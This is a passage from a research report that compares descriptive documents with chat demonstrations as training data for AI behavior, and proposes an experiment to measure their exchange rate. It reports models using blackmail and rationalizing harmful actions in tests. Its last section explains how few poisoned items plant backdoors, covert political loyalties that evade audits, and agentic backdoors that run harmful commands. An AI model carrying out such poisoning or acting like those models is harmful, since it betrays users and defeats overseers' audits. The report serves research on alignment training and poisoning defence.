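Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The Dispatch figure is for documents without any decisive demonstrations, and Li and colleagues' figure is for documents added to demonstrations. A rough estimate is that the Dispatch documents in a mixture were worth 680 demonstrations, which lowers their figure to about 73,000 tokens per demonstration. Even without that estimate, the documents can't have been worth more than about 8,000 demonstrations, because the mixture reached 88% and 8,192 demonstrations reached 98%. The Dispatch figure for a mixture is therefore at least about 6,200 tokens per demonstration. Counting each document once instead of four times lowers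 this minimum to about 1,600, which is still well above Li and colleagues' 850.

The rest of the gap seems to come mostly from the demonstrations. The table sets the effects side by side.

| | Dispatch, Gemma 3 12B | Email agent, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of documents | 43 points from 50 million tokens | 43 points from 41 million tokens |
| Effect of demonstrations | 43 points from 164 | 20 points from about 10,000 |

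Adding the documents took Qwen2.5 from 48% with demonstrations alone to 5% with both, a drop of 43 points. Percentage points on two unrelated tests aren't strictly comparable, and in one experiment the documents were combined with demonstrations. Even so, the documents had similar effects per token in the two experiments, whereas a Dispatch demonstration had over a hundred times the effect of a demonstration in the email test. Li and colleagues' documents look so valuable largely because the demonstrations had so little effect.

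An obvious explanation is that demonstrations work better than descriptions when the test resembles them, and descriptions do relatively better when it doesn't. A Dispatch demonstration shows a clerk assigning a crew, and the test uses the same task in new wording. Li and colleagues' demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, but their test was a long task with email, tools and a threat that the model had to discover. The Charter rules are the cleanest evidence for this explanation, because the models, documents and demonstrations were all the same. Documents added nothing on the five demonstrated rules but up to 34 points on the two that weren't demonstrated.

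But documents don't always do better than chats on unfamiliar tests. Google DeepMind used four tests that all differed from the training chats. The chat data helped on all four, while the documents helped only on most of them.

Documents can also lose their effect as tests become less like the situations they describe. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports an experiment on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs choose well, and another on the same amount in which they choose badly. Both then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the first copy chose better than an untreated model and the second chose worse. The two copies scored about the same on all but two of the more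 realistic chat tests. On tests with agents, neither copy differed from the untreated model on average.

Both copies did at least as well in the chat tests as the untreated model, even though one had been trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI misbehavior more salient to the model, however the AIs in them behaved. If that also happened in the email test, some of the effect that looks like learning from a spec would come from any large set of documents on the topic.

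Salience can't explain the cheese test, where two sets of documents led to two different traits. The email test also provides evidence against it. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules, using equal amounts of training data for each. One stated only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action 20% of the time. The rate fell to 12% with more detailed rules and to 2% with explanations, so the content of the documents mattered, not just their subject. OpenAI's result may be weak evidence about mixtures, because the later training contained no demonstrations of good conduct to combine with the documents.

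Another possibility is that documents are valuable when they supply reasons that the demonstrations lack. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled their tests of harmful behavior and in which the assistant always behaved well. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Resemblance to the test isn't all that makes a demonstration effective. The researchers got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gives a user thoughtful advice about an ethical dilemma as from 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test.

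Li and colleagues' savings in Qwen3 point the same way. The documents saved 60-fold when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and only 10-fold when they had it, as expected if the documents and the reasoning taught the model some of the same things. Dispatch doesn't fit this explanation, because the assistant's reply was one line without any reasoning, yet the documents were worth very little per token. Adding a phrase to the replies that attributed the choice to the Charter also made little difference. A missing reason may matter less when a model can work out what to do from the examples alone.

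## Confounds: length, format, repetition and order

In published results, one demonstration has had the same effect as anywhere from about one descriptive document to several hundred. Part of that range comes from real differences between behaviors and models. But the texts also differed in length, wording and format, and researchers used them at different points in training. Any of these can change the measured ratio of documents to demonstrations, even if descriptions work equally well in every case.

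### Length, and what to count

Sheshadri and colleagues used 40,000 documents and 3,000 demonstrations, a ratio of 13 to 1 by number of items. The ratio in tokens depends on their lengths. For four of the behaviors, Nutter and colleagues counted an average of 13.7 million tokens of documents, or about 340 per document. The best stand-in for the original demonstrations is the set used in concealment training, which came from the same pipeline. Those demonstrations averaged about 750 tokens each in the KTO version and 960 in the ordinary version, so 3,000 of them would total between 2.2 and 2.9 million tokens.

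Only the assistant's messages bear loss. The table assumes that they make up at least half of each demonstration.

| Unit | Documents | Demonstrations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 40,000 | 3,000 | 13 |
| Tokens | 13.7 million | 2.2–2.9 million | 5–6 |
| Loss-bearing tokens | 13.7 million | 1.1–2.9 million | 5–12 |
| Updates to the weights | 5,000 | 750 | 7 |

The ratio is lower in tokens than in items because an AuditBench document is less than half as long as a demonstration. The token ratio is between 6 and 8 for concern about animal welfare, but only 3 or 4 for hardcoded test answers, because those demonstrations contain code and are roughly 1,300 to 1,600 tokens long.

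The count of updates has its own problems. Half of the chats in the demonstration training were on ordinary topics, so the demonstrations made up only about 375 updates' worth of text, which brings the ratio back to 13. The count also depends on batch size. Nutter and colleagues updated Llama's weights after every 8 documents and Qwen's after every 16, so the same documents took about 5,000 updates for Llama and 2,500 for Qwen.

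The number of loss-bearing tokens in a demonstration also varies. A demonstration from Dispatch has only 6 to 24, while one from AuditBench has several hundred if the assistant wrote at least half of it.

Loss-bearing tokens can be an especially misleading unit for replies as short as those in Dispatch. When the assistant writes "Assignment: R328=Kest", the user's message has already supplied everything except the choice of crew. Training software usually averages the loss over the tokens in a batch, and common training methods keep the size of each update fairly steady however much text the batch contains. At the same learning rate, a few short replies can therefore move the weights about as far as several long documents. This helps explain how the 12B Dispatch result could be 76 documents per demonstration but 7,800 loss-bearing document tokens per loss-bearing demonstration token.

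An experimenter can make the units agree more closely by writing documents and replies of similar length, and should report all four counts either way. The training method needs to match as well. Sheshadri and colleagues trained an adapter of the same size for both kinds of data, whereas Baines and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on the Dispatch documents but only an adapter on the demonstrations. It is hard to say which kind of text this difference favored.

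### Repetition and variety

The 12,500 Dispatch documents that matched 164 demonstrations each appeared four times in training, and each demonstration apparently appeared twice. Counting every appearance, 50,000 documents matched 328 demonstrations, a ratio of about 150 to 1 rather than 76 to 1. The lower figure could mislead someone whose documents will appear only once in training. But repeating a document isn't equivalent to adding a new one, because several passes through fewer documents can change behavior more than one pass through many, even when the total number of tokens is the same.

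Documents also differ in how much of their text concerns the behavior. Nutter and colleagues print the opening of one AuditBench document, a letter from the invented company to a grants officer at Stanford. About a hundred words on addresses and a disputed invoice come before any mention of what the assistant did, and the training loss is computed on all of them.

In Dispatch, the Charter documents covered twelve topics in equal shares. Three of these topics never decided a choice in the main test: the two rules that no demonstration showed, and what to do when no crew qualifies. If the documents on these three topics contributed nothing, leaving them out would lower the rate from 76 documents per demonstration to 57. They probably contributed something, since every document also had to make clear that the clerk's aim is to follow the Charter.

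Larger doses can also contain more varied documents, which makes the effect of variety easy to mistake for the effect of dose. Baines and colleagues planned their documents in 68 formats, from incident reports to oral histories, and made each larger dose by adding documents to the smaller one. All 24 combinations of topic and style appeared even in the smallest dose. But the Charter documents included all 68 formats only at 12.5 million distinct tokens (the 50-million-token dose) and above, so part of the gain from larger Charter doses may come from a wider range of formats. The Coin documents had every format by a tenth of that amount. To separate the effects of variety and dose, an experimenter could include every format at every dose, then vary the number of formats at a fixed dose.

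Worked cases inside documents make descriptions look more effective than they are, as results from the Dispatch models trained without such cases showed. Removing these cases takes some care, and the model that reviewed the Dispatch documents had to reject any supposedly qualitative document that applied the rules to a set of crews and reached a decision. AuditBench's documents describe evaluations that caught the assistant misbehaving, so they may well contain examples of the behavior.

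### Style and authorship

If a test rewards incidental habits a model picks up from chats, demonstrations will seem to teach more of the behavior than they do, and the exchange rate will be too high.

Google DeepMind's team tested for a style confound in Gemini. Many of the synthetic training replies opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team suspected that these openings led the model to endorse delusions. Removing those examples cut such openings from 26% to 20% of the model's replies, but the model resisted delusions about as well as before.

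Many of the team's early documents repeated the same plot, in which a character criticized something Gemini had done, then suddenly realized Gemini had been right. The team thinks this gave the model a confusing signal. To find such patterns before training, the team asked a language model to list recurring features in batches of text, merged the lists, and counted how often each feature appeared in a larger sample. This check works on both documents and chats, so an experimenter could use it to compare them.

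Scoring can also help. Nutter and colleagues asked their judge six questions, including whether training appeared to have influenced the behavior itself rather than the style.

The two kinds of data also had different writers. AuditBench's documents came from a smaller model than its demonstrations did. Worse writing could have made the documents less effective, although the smaller model worked from a detailed brief. In Dispatch, a program generated the demonstrations from 100 templates, and several language models wrote the documents. Some of the text in the largest dose, a billion presented tokens, came from a different mix of models. Results did not improve from 190 million tokens to a billion, probably because the effect had leveled off, but a change in text quality could have contributed.

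Baines and colleagues reduced confounds in their comparison of Coin and Charter. A planner that was shown neither rule chose the title, audience and summary of each document, and the same model then wrote both versions. A study of descriptions and demonstrations could similarly give one model a scenario and have it write both a report about the assistant and a conversation with the assistant.

### The format of the test

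Most tests of behavior are conversations, so they resemble demonstrations much more than they resemble documents. The resemblance is especially close in AuditBench's test of strength, because Sheshadri and colleagues generated its scenarios with the same pipeline that produced the demonstrations. Models trained on transcripts were therefore tested on new conversations of a kind they had seen in training. This probably makes demonstrations look better and raises the exchange rate.

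Dispatch has a milder version of the same problem. Its designers trained on 90 of their 100 templates and tested on the other 10, so the test wording was new but the task was the same. To check whether the fixed form of the reply mattered, they also trained models on more varied replies and found no major difference in the documents' effect.

Baines and colleagues tried reminding the 27B Gemma during the test that it was an AI dispatcher, or telling it to follow the Charter. Neither produced a significant improvement, and only a prompt with the full list of rules did. So, at least in that model, the difficulty was not just that it had learned the rules from the documents but didn't recognize when to use them.

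In other settings, a cue can matter a great deal. Documents about the test's own subject tend to work better. Some researchers put a special tag at the start of each document so that its content comes up less in unrelated conversations. When Nutter and colleagues did this with Qwen, the behavior score of the chat model trained on documents fell by 12.8 points, about a third of the documents' effect. The exchange rate would therefore be higher for tagged documents than for the same documents without tags.

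Some tests favor documents instead, such as the plain-text tool that exposed many of AuditBench's document models. A fair comparison needs tests in several formats, including one unlike either kind of training text, such as a long task with tools.

### Later training

Later training can weaken what a model learned earlier. This probably raised the exchange rate in Dispatch, where the documents came first and the demonstrations last.

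The clearest evidence of such losses comes from a different experiment. Cho and colleagues had trained Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on documents about a constitution for AI, along with a control trained only on ordinary text. Both then went through chat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues tested how often the later versions used blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it. They also used grafting to add the weight changes from training on the documents to the control after its later training.

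| Blackmail rate | No constitutional documents | Documents before later training | Documents' change added afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat fine-tuning | 19% | 0% | |
| After chat fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

The documents cut the rate by 19 points at first, by only 5.5 after chat fine-tuning, and by almost 36 when their change in weights was applied last. Measuring only one of these versions could therefore make the same documents look almost useless or extremely effective. The last column isn't quite a reversed order of training, though, because the change in weights came from an earlier version of the model.

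The effect of demonstrations can depend even more on which model the training starts from. Nutter and colleagues also tested chats in which an assistant gives bad medical or financial advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. When they trained the chat version of Qwen3-14B directly on these chats, it gave misaligned answers to 15% of unrelated questions after the medical data and 17% after the financial data. When they instead trained the base model and transferred the change to the chat version, the rates were 0.13% and zero. They had to multiply the change by 2.5 to 3 to bring the misbehavior back.

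In the same model, transferring the change from the AuditBench documents preserved about 80% of its effect, a gain of 29 points instead of 36. A comparison that used transferred changes for both kinds of data could therefore make demonstrations look far weaker than documents. (The test with bad advice measured how far the misbehavior spread, so the narrower habit may have survived better.)

OpenAI's experiment shows how reasoning training can change the effect of descriptions. It used 230,000 documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs from earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who had reported about 75% aligned answers after the good documents and 60% after the bad ones. In OpenAI's model, the gap on the same kind of multiple-choice question was smaller, and all the scores were much higher. As reinforcement learning went on, the copy trained on good documents stayed level or declined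 slightly, while the copy trained on bad ones improved and then got worse.

On the chat tests, every score except the one for blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that this improvement mattered more than which documents the model had seen. Even training on mathematics and coding can therefore change a behavior more than the documents do. The study leaves open whether the documents' effect would have lasted better with a different kind of document or with more than 340 million tokens.

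The type of later training matters as well as its amount. In one version of Dispatch, Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous demonstrations with reinforcement learning on tasks that were still ambiguous, so either motive could earn the reward. They used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, to which they had added the documents' effect by grafting.

With ordinary demonstrations, the Charter documents raised this model's rate of Charter choices by 34 points according to the paper's text, or by 20 according to its full results. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points. All the models ended up choosing the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time.

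When the model could reason in writing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage at first, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and used the rules to narrow down the crews, but then chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

An exchange rate measured in a model trained only to imitate examples could therefore be badly wrong for a model that later goes through reinforcement learning. Nobody has tested whether decisive demonstrations would lose as much of their effect as the documents did. An experimenter could test this by training one model on documents and another on decisive demonstrations at the same point, then giving both the same further training and testing them after every stage. A second pair of models could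 get the shared training first, which would show how much the result depended on the order.

### Model size

The documents seemed to have no effect on the smallest Gemma in Dispatch, which has 4 billion parameters, while the larger models followed them. Baines and colleagues conclude that documents have no effect below a certain model size and a consistent effect above it. This could suggest that descriptions need a more capable model than demonstrations do, but the results for small numbers of demonstrations make that less clear.

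| Charter choices | Neither | 50 million tokens of documents | 164 Charter demonstrations | 8,192 Charter demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 12% | 11% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 62% | 84% | 97% |

(In every column but the last, the remaining demonstrations were ambiguous. The 4B model also took a slightly different version of the test.)

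Like the documents, the 164 decisive demonstrations had almost no effect on the 4B model. The model could learn the Charter when every demonstration supported it, so it lacked the ability to learn a preference from weak evidence of either kind. An experiment on this model alone would show too little effect to give a useful exchange rate between documents and demonstrations.

The model learned something from the Charter documents. After 50 million tokens of them, and before any demonstrations, 46% of its answers were unreadable, compared with 94% of the control's.

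Between the 12B and 27B models, the effect of the documents fell from 43 points to 36, while the effect of 164 demonstrations rose from 43 to 58. If that pattern held, the exchange rate would rise with model size. But documents had a strong effect on GLM, which is larger still, and GLM differs from the Gemma models in far more than size. Meinke and Evans found no clear trend in their earlier models either. Isolating the effect of size would require several models from one family, each trained on the same doses. In the Dispatch grid, only the larger models received the largest doses, so the effect of size can't be isolated at those doses.

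### Ceilings and damage

When a score is near its limit, more training can't change it much. After 8,192 Charter demonstrations, all the Dispatch models, including those trained on Coin documents, chose the Charter at least 92% of the time. At that level, documents appear to have no effect, even if they would have one with fewer demonstrations. In the Nemotron result, the score reached its lower limit. The documents had already reduced blackmail to zero before chat fine-tuning, so their effect at that point may have been stronger than 19 points suggests. These limits can bias the exchange rate in either direction, depending on which dose was larger than necessary. The simplest remedy is to use smaller doses and harder tests.

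Damage from training is harder to spot because it can improve a model's score on safety tests. Many of these tests count harmful actions, and a model that can no longer use its tools will take fewer of them. Google DeepMind's team ran into this problem when it trained models on documents after chat training, and had to work out whether a model was refusing to carry out an action or had lost the ability to. If the documents do more damage than the demonstrations, such a test will make the documents look more valuable.

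Nutter and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a short course of chat training, then trained it on AuditBench's documents about animal welfare. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 82% to 3%. A version trained on the documents before the chat training got 92%, but showed the behavior less strongly. It scored 46 on the behavior, compared with 66 for the damaged model and 29 for a control. The researchers note that stronger behavior often comes with more damage, and recommend comparing methods at equal strength of behavior. The same advice applies to comparing documents with demonstrations.

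Mixing in ordinary data can limit the harm from training on descriptions or demonstrations, but a fair comparison needs the same ordinary data in both. AuditBench mixed it only with the demonstrations. Its absence may have left the models trained on documents more damaged and more likely to show the behavior everywhere. Google DeepMind's team warns that a model can learn "always do Y" from data that only shows "if X then Y". Testing on requests where the behavior would be out of place helps detect this.

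Damage that makes a model's answers unreadable can also hide an effect. In Dispatch, GLM's control chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on 164 Coin demonstrations. The model that had also trained on 190 million tokens of Coin documents did so only 62% of the time, but the other 38% of its answers were unreadable. It chose the cheapest crew in practically every answer that could be read, so the lower rate isn't evidence that the documents turned it against Coin.

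## An experiment that would measure the exchange rate

A direct measurement could use a grid much like the Dispatch grid of Baines and colleagues, but add small doses of demonstrations, leave worked examples out of the documents, and repeat the training several times for each condition. A chat model of about 14 billion parameters, such as Qwen3-14B, is large enough to learn from documents and small enough to train about 200 times.

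### The behaviors and the texts

The main behavior could be Tessel's lean toward Veldania. Veldania doesn't exist, so the lean is harmless and no model has an opinion of the country from pretraining. Testing a second behavior would show whether the rate carries over. AuditBench has some mild ones, such as growing defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data and the programs that generate it, but an experimenter would have to generate the texts again, because they used different models to write the documents and the demonstrations.

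Both kinds of text should come from one specification, a page on what Tessel does and why. A planner without access to the specification lists scenarios, such as a minister asking about steel tariffs. For each scenario, a single model writes a document describing how Tessel handles such questions and a chat in which Tessel handles one. The documents and the assistant's replies should both run to about 400 tokens. A second model rejects any document that quotes Tessel or describes a case through to its outcome. In the main Dispatch corpora, about 81% of documents passed review. At that rate, 50,000 usable documents would take about 62,000 drafts, and probably more with this stricter filter.

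A small trial should come first. Baines and colleagues recommend testing a new setting on a public chat model before running anything expensive, and report that they lost time by skipping this step. They adjusted the prices in Dispatch until a control model chose about evenly between the two motives. The equivalent here is to adjust the quality of Veldania's offers. If the offers are slightly worse than the alternatives, an untrained model might favor them about 10% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for the rate to rise.

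### The grid

The grid crosses five doses of descriptions (0, 400, 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000) with five of demonstrations (0, 10, 40, 160 and 640), for 25 conditions. The nonzero doses rise fivefold at each step for descriptions and fourfold for demonstrations, so they are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis of a dose-response curve.

Every model trains on 50,000 documents and 640 chats. In the condition with 2,000 descriptions and 40 demonstrations, the other 48,000 documents and 600 chats are filler on unrelated subjects, from the same generator and in the same formats. This keeps the amount of text and the number of updates the same across conditions. The experimenter shuffles everything into one stage of training, so neither kind of text has the advantage of coming last.

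With the invented curves from the theory section, these doses would produce between 22% and 76% of the maximum effect for descriptions, and between 9% and 86% for demonstrations. That fits a guide to testing drugs on blood cancer cells, *Standardized assays to monitor drug sensitivity in hematologic cancers*, which recommends doses that give between 10% and 90%. The real curves may be different, so the trial should include three or four doses of descriptions alone and three or four of demonstrations alone. *Optimized Rhombic Experimental Dynamic Checkerboard Designs to Elucidate Pharmacodynamic Drug Interactions* describes a similar approach for antibiotics, using a grid of only 16 combinations and doses at which each drug alone has 20%, 50% and 80% of its maximum effect.

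Each repeat of a condition uses a different *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. In this experiment, the seed should also determine which texts the model sees. At a dose of ten demonstrations, the results may depend heavily on which ten are chosen, and repeats that all used the same ten would not show this.

### Cheaper designs and what they miss

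Drug researchers often can't test every combination of doses. One alternative is to fix the mixing ratio and vary only the total dose. Here, that could mean testing four doses of descriptions alone, four of demonstrations alone, and four each of two mixtures, one with 25 descriptions per demonstration and one with 250. The simplest design is a two-by-two, which uses one dose of each type and compares neither, descriptions only, demonstrations only, and both.

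| Design | Conditions | Exchange rate | Tests for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 25 | at any level that both curves reach | every rule, over the whole range of mixtures |
| Two fixed mixing ratios | 17 | the same | every rule, but only at those two ratios |
| Two-by-two | 4 | none | plain addition, Bliss and log-odds, at one pair of doses |

The risk with fixed ratios is choosing the wrong ones. *Relative Contributions of Norepinephrine and Serotonin Transporters to Antinociceptive Synergy* tested combinations of morphine and atomoxetine in rats and found that some ratios were synergistic and others only additive. The study first added a fixed dose of one drug to varying doses of the other, then used the results to choose a ratio for the confirming experiment. The same order would also make sense for anyone who can't afford the full grid.

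The two-by-two can't test Loewe's rule, because that requires knowing how much of each kind alone would match the mixture's effect, and one dose of each isn't enough to work that out. In the theory section's invented example, the mixture reached 45%, well above the 31.8% that Loewe's rule predicted from two gently rising curves. But much steeper curves also pass through the same results for each kind alone. If both have a steepness of 3 and the same maximum as before, the rule predicts 53.4%, and the mixture's 45% is below the prediction. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, cite a rule of thumb that an experiment with fewer than three doses of either drug is unlikely to demonstrate synergy.

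### What to measure

Each model should take three main tests, all beginning with a line that tells it that it is Tessel:

- **Near:** new policy conversations like those in the demonstrations.
- **Far:** a long office task with email and tools, in which the model has to choose a supplier and one bid is Veldanian.
- **Stated knowledge:** open questions about what Tessel is like.

The exchange rate will probably differ between them. For stated knowledge, the curve for descriptions may level off early. *Propensities Please* (2026), which uses synthetic documents to expose models that only pretend to be aligned, reports good recall of one or two key facts after about a million tokens, or 2,500 documents of the length proposed here. The largest dose in the grid is 20 times that.

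About 1,000 test conversations per model would keep the noise from the near test below two percentage points. The far test costs more per trial, so it may have to use fewer. To catch side effects, each model could also take a standard mathematics test, which would detect damage, and answer ordinary questions where any mention of Veldania would be out of place. Baines and colleagues also suggest writing some very easy test cases in advance. In an early version of Dispatch, such cases showed that the Charter didn't always determine which crew to choose, and that models chose the cheapest one when it didn't.

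### How many training runs

The simplest measure of interaction compares four conditions under plain addition:

interaction = P(both) − P(descriptions) − P(demonstrations) + P(neither).

If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ percentage points, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of σ/√*n*. The errors in the four averages are independent, so their variances add, whether the formula adds or subtracts the averages. The interaction therefore has four times the variance of one average and twice the standard error, or 2σ/√*n*.

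To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, as the statistics post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. With σ = 5 and an interaction of 10 points, that means

10 = 2.8 × (2 × 5) / √*n*,

so *n* = 7.84, or eight seeds for each of the four conditions. (Nine would be safer, since the experimenter also has to estimate σ from the same runs.)

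The assumed spread of 5 points is plausible but uncertain. In Dispatch, the standard deviation among the four 12B controls with ambiguous demonstrations was 4.7 points, and among the four 27B controls it was 7.7. With 164 Charter demonstrations, the figures were 3.8 and 2.6. Those figures are rough, since the controls weren't pure repeats. The number of seeds is very sensitive to the spread:

| Spread between seeds | Seeds per condition for a 5-point interaction | For 10 points | For 15 points |
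|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 points | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 points | 81 | 21 | 9 |

Studies so far have usually run each condition once. If the spread between runs is 5 points, that design would detect a 10-point interaction only about 17% of the time. The positive results that were significant would average about 25 points instead of 10, because only overestimates would be large enough to reach significance.

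The exchange rate depends only on the nine conditions that contain at most one kind of text, so those should get eight seeds each. One mixture that the experimenter picks in advance, such as 2,000 descriptions with 40 demonstrations, should also get eight. The other fifteen mixtures can get three each, for a total of 125 runs. The interaction averaged over all sixteen mixtures would then have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so an average interaction of 6 or 7 points would be detectable.

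The exchange rate would be less precise. If the true rate at half the maximum effect were 50 descriptions per demonstration, as with the invented curves, the 95% interval would be very roughly 30 to 84. A flatter curve would widen the interval, because a small error in the effect would then become a large error in the dose.

### The analysis

The first step is to fit one curve to the results for descriptions alone and another to those for demonstrations alone, with a shared starting rate. The free software package described by Ritz and colleagues can fit these curves and calculate confidence intervals for ratios of doses. Its methods assume independent observations, but a thousand answers from one trained model are all affected by the same random variation in its training run, so each model's rate should count as a single observation.

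The experimenter then reads off the exchange rate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the lower of the two curves' maximums. By default, the software measures each dose against its own curve, so the experimenter must specify fixed levels of effect instead.

For the interaction, one option is to add a single term to Loewe's equation and fit it to the whole grid:

*d* / D(*e*) + *m* / M(*e*) + α × √(*d* × *m* / (D(*e*) × M(*e*))) = 1.

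When α is zero, this is Loewe's rule. When α is positive, the mixture needs smaller doses than the rule predicts. With α = 1, for example, a third of the matching dose of each kind would be enough, instead of half.

The experimenter should write down this equation, the chosen mixture and the main test before training any models. The experimenter should also report the Bliss and log-odds predictions, which also cover mixtures whose effects are too large for Loewe's rule.

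### Changing the order of training

The main grid shuffles all the texts together, but developers usually train on documents first and chats later. Two more sets of runs, one with all the documents before all the chats and one with the reverse, would show how much the order matters. Each set would repeat the four conditions at 2,000 descriptions and 40 demonstrations, with eight seeds per condition, for 64 more runs in total. The learning rate should stay constant, as it did in *Propensities Please*, because lowering it over time, as is more common, would weaken the effect of whatever came last.

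Changing the order of the texts affects both how recently the model saw each one and which texts share an update. In the shuffled version, with 16 items per update, a chat usually shares its update with 15 documents. In the other two versions, a chat shares its update with other chats. If the results differ, a further test could keep the order but change which texts share an update.

With eight seeds, the experiment could detect a 7-point change in any one condition, but only a change of about 14 points in the interaction. The 32 shuffled models for the same four conditions could also all go through the same ordinary chat training, with tests before and after, to show whether the effects of descriptions or demonstrations fade faster.

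Another useful arm would train the base model on the documents. Baines and colleagues compared three ways of adding the same 16 million tokens of documents in Dispatch: before chat training, when chat training was 90% complete, and by grafting. Nutter and colleagues released code for grafting, which avoids repeating the chat training for every dose. Grafting taught a behavior about as strongly as direct training did in a model of 284 billion parameters, but not in Llama, so an experimenter would first need to check a few grafted models against fully trained ones.

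The 189 runs of the grid and the two order arms would use about 3.8 billion tokens for each behavior. The largest single Dispatch run used about 2 billion, half of them general text, on a model that applies 12 billion parameters to each token. The experiment for one behavior would therefore take a little over twice as much computing as that run.

### What would settle the questions

A stable exchange rate would be roughly the same at all three levels of effect. A reasonable standard is that the interval for the ratio of the rate at 75% to the rate at 25% lies entirely between one third and three. Finding no difference between the rates isn't enough, because a noisy experiment would also find none. With eight seeds per dose, the experiment could just about meet this standard if the true ratio were close to one. The invented curves would clearly fail it, because their rate rises from 17 to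 50 to 150. If the effect of descriptions leveled off well below that of demonstrations, that would also count against a stable rate.

The rate could also be constant within each test but differ between the near and far tests. The results so far suggest that descriptions will do relatively better on the far test. If the rate were 50 on the near test and 5 on the far test, a developer could still use both figures, but no single rate would describe the behavior. Similarly, if the rates for the Veldania lean and the defense of inanimate objects were very different, a developer could use each one, but no single rate would cover both behaviors.

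The strongest evidence for superadditivity would be a value of α clearly above zero, with the chosen mixture also clearly above the Bliss and log-odds predictions. If the mixture exceeds only Loewe's prediction, whether it counts as superadditive depends on the choice of rule, and the experimenter should report that. An interaction near zero would still be informative, because its 95% interval for the chosen mixture under plain addition would extend about 7 points either way, enough to rule out an interaction of 10 points. If the mixture were superadditive only when the documents came first, that would support the idea that descriptions change how a model interprets later demonstrations.

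## What the answer changes in estimates of an attacker's cost

Estimates of an attacker's cost usually start from the number of poisoned items. The best-known number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

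### What the 250 documents did

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger, and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total. Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

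The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the effect on both was about the same. If the effect depended on the share of poisoned data, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gave the same result when the researchers resumed pretraining a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned items mattered much more than their share of the data, although the model needed more of them when many fell in the same update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned items.

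They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo separately to switch to German. For the German backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The formulas they fitted to their fine-tuning results imply that a dataset 100 times larger requires only three to five more poisoned examples.

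The number of examples needed is less stable when other conditions change. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised it from 20 to 90.

All these poisoned items show the unwanted output itself, whether gibberish, German or a harmful answer, so they are demonstrations or close to it. Anyone who uses 250 as the number of descriptive web pages an attacker needs assumes that one description has as much effect as one demonstration. They also assume that a disposition such as Tessel's lean toward Veldania is as easy to teach as gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data.

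### Counts for harder behaviors

A covert loyalty seems to need far more training examples than a simple backdoor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to produce each behavior. The backdoor, a fixed sentence produced by a fixed trigger, worked every time after training on fewer than 900 examples. With the narrow secret loyalty, the model favored one politician, but only in conversations of a certain kind. They needed their full set of about 60,000 conversations to make this appear in about 70% of the relevant tests.

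That is over 60 times as many, though the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the larger file includes conversations that teach the model when to behave normally.

Lamerton and Roger also varied the share of poisoned data from 12.5% down to about 3%, while keeping the number of times the model saw a poisoned conversation at roughly 48,000. The loyalty appeared in 56% to 65% of tests, with no clear trend. So the finding that count matters more than share may extend to loyalties, at least over this fourfold range, even though the count is much higher here.

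These were all demonstrations too, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on poisoned data, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a harmful command. One version of the poison described this behavior in ordinary prose, and the other demonstrated it in chat transcripts. Each made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

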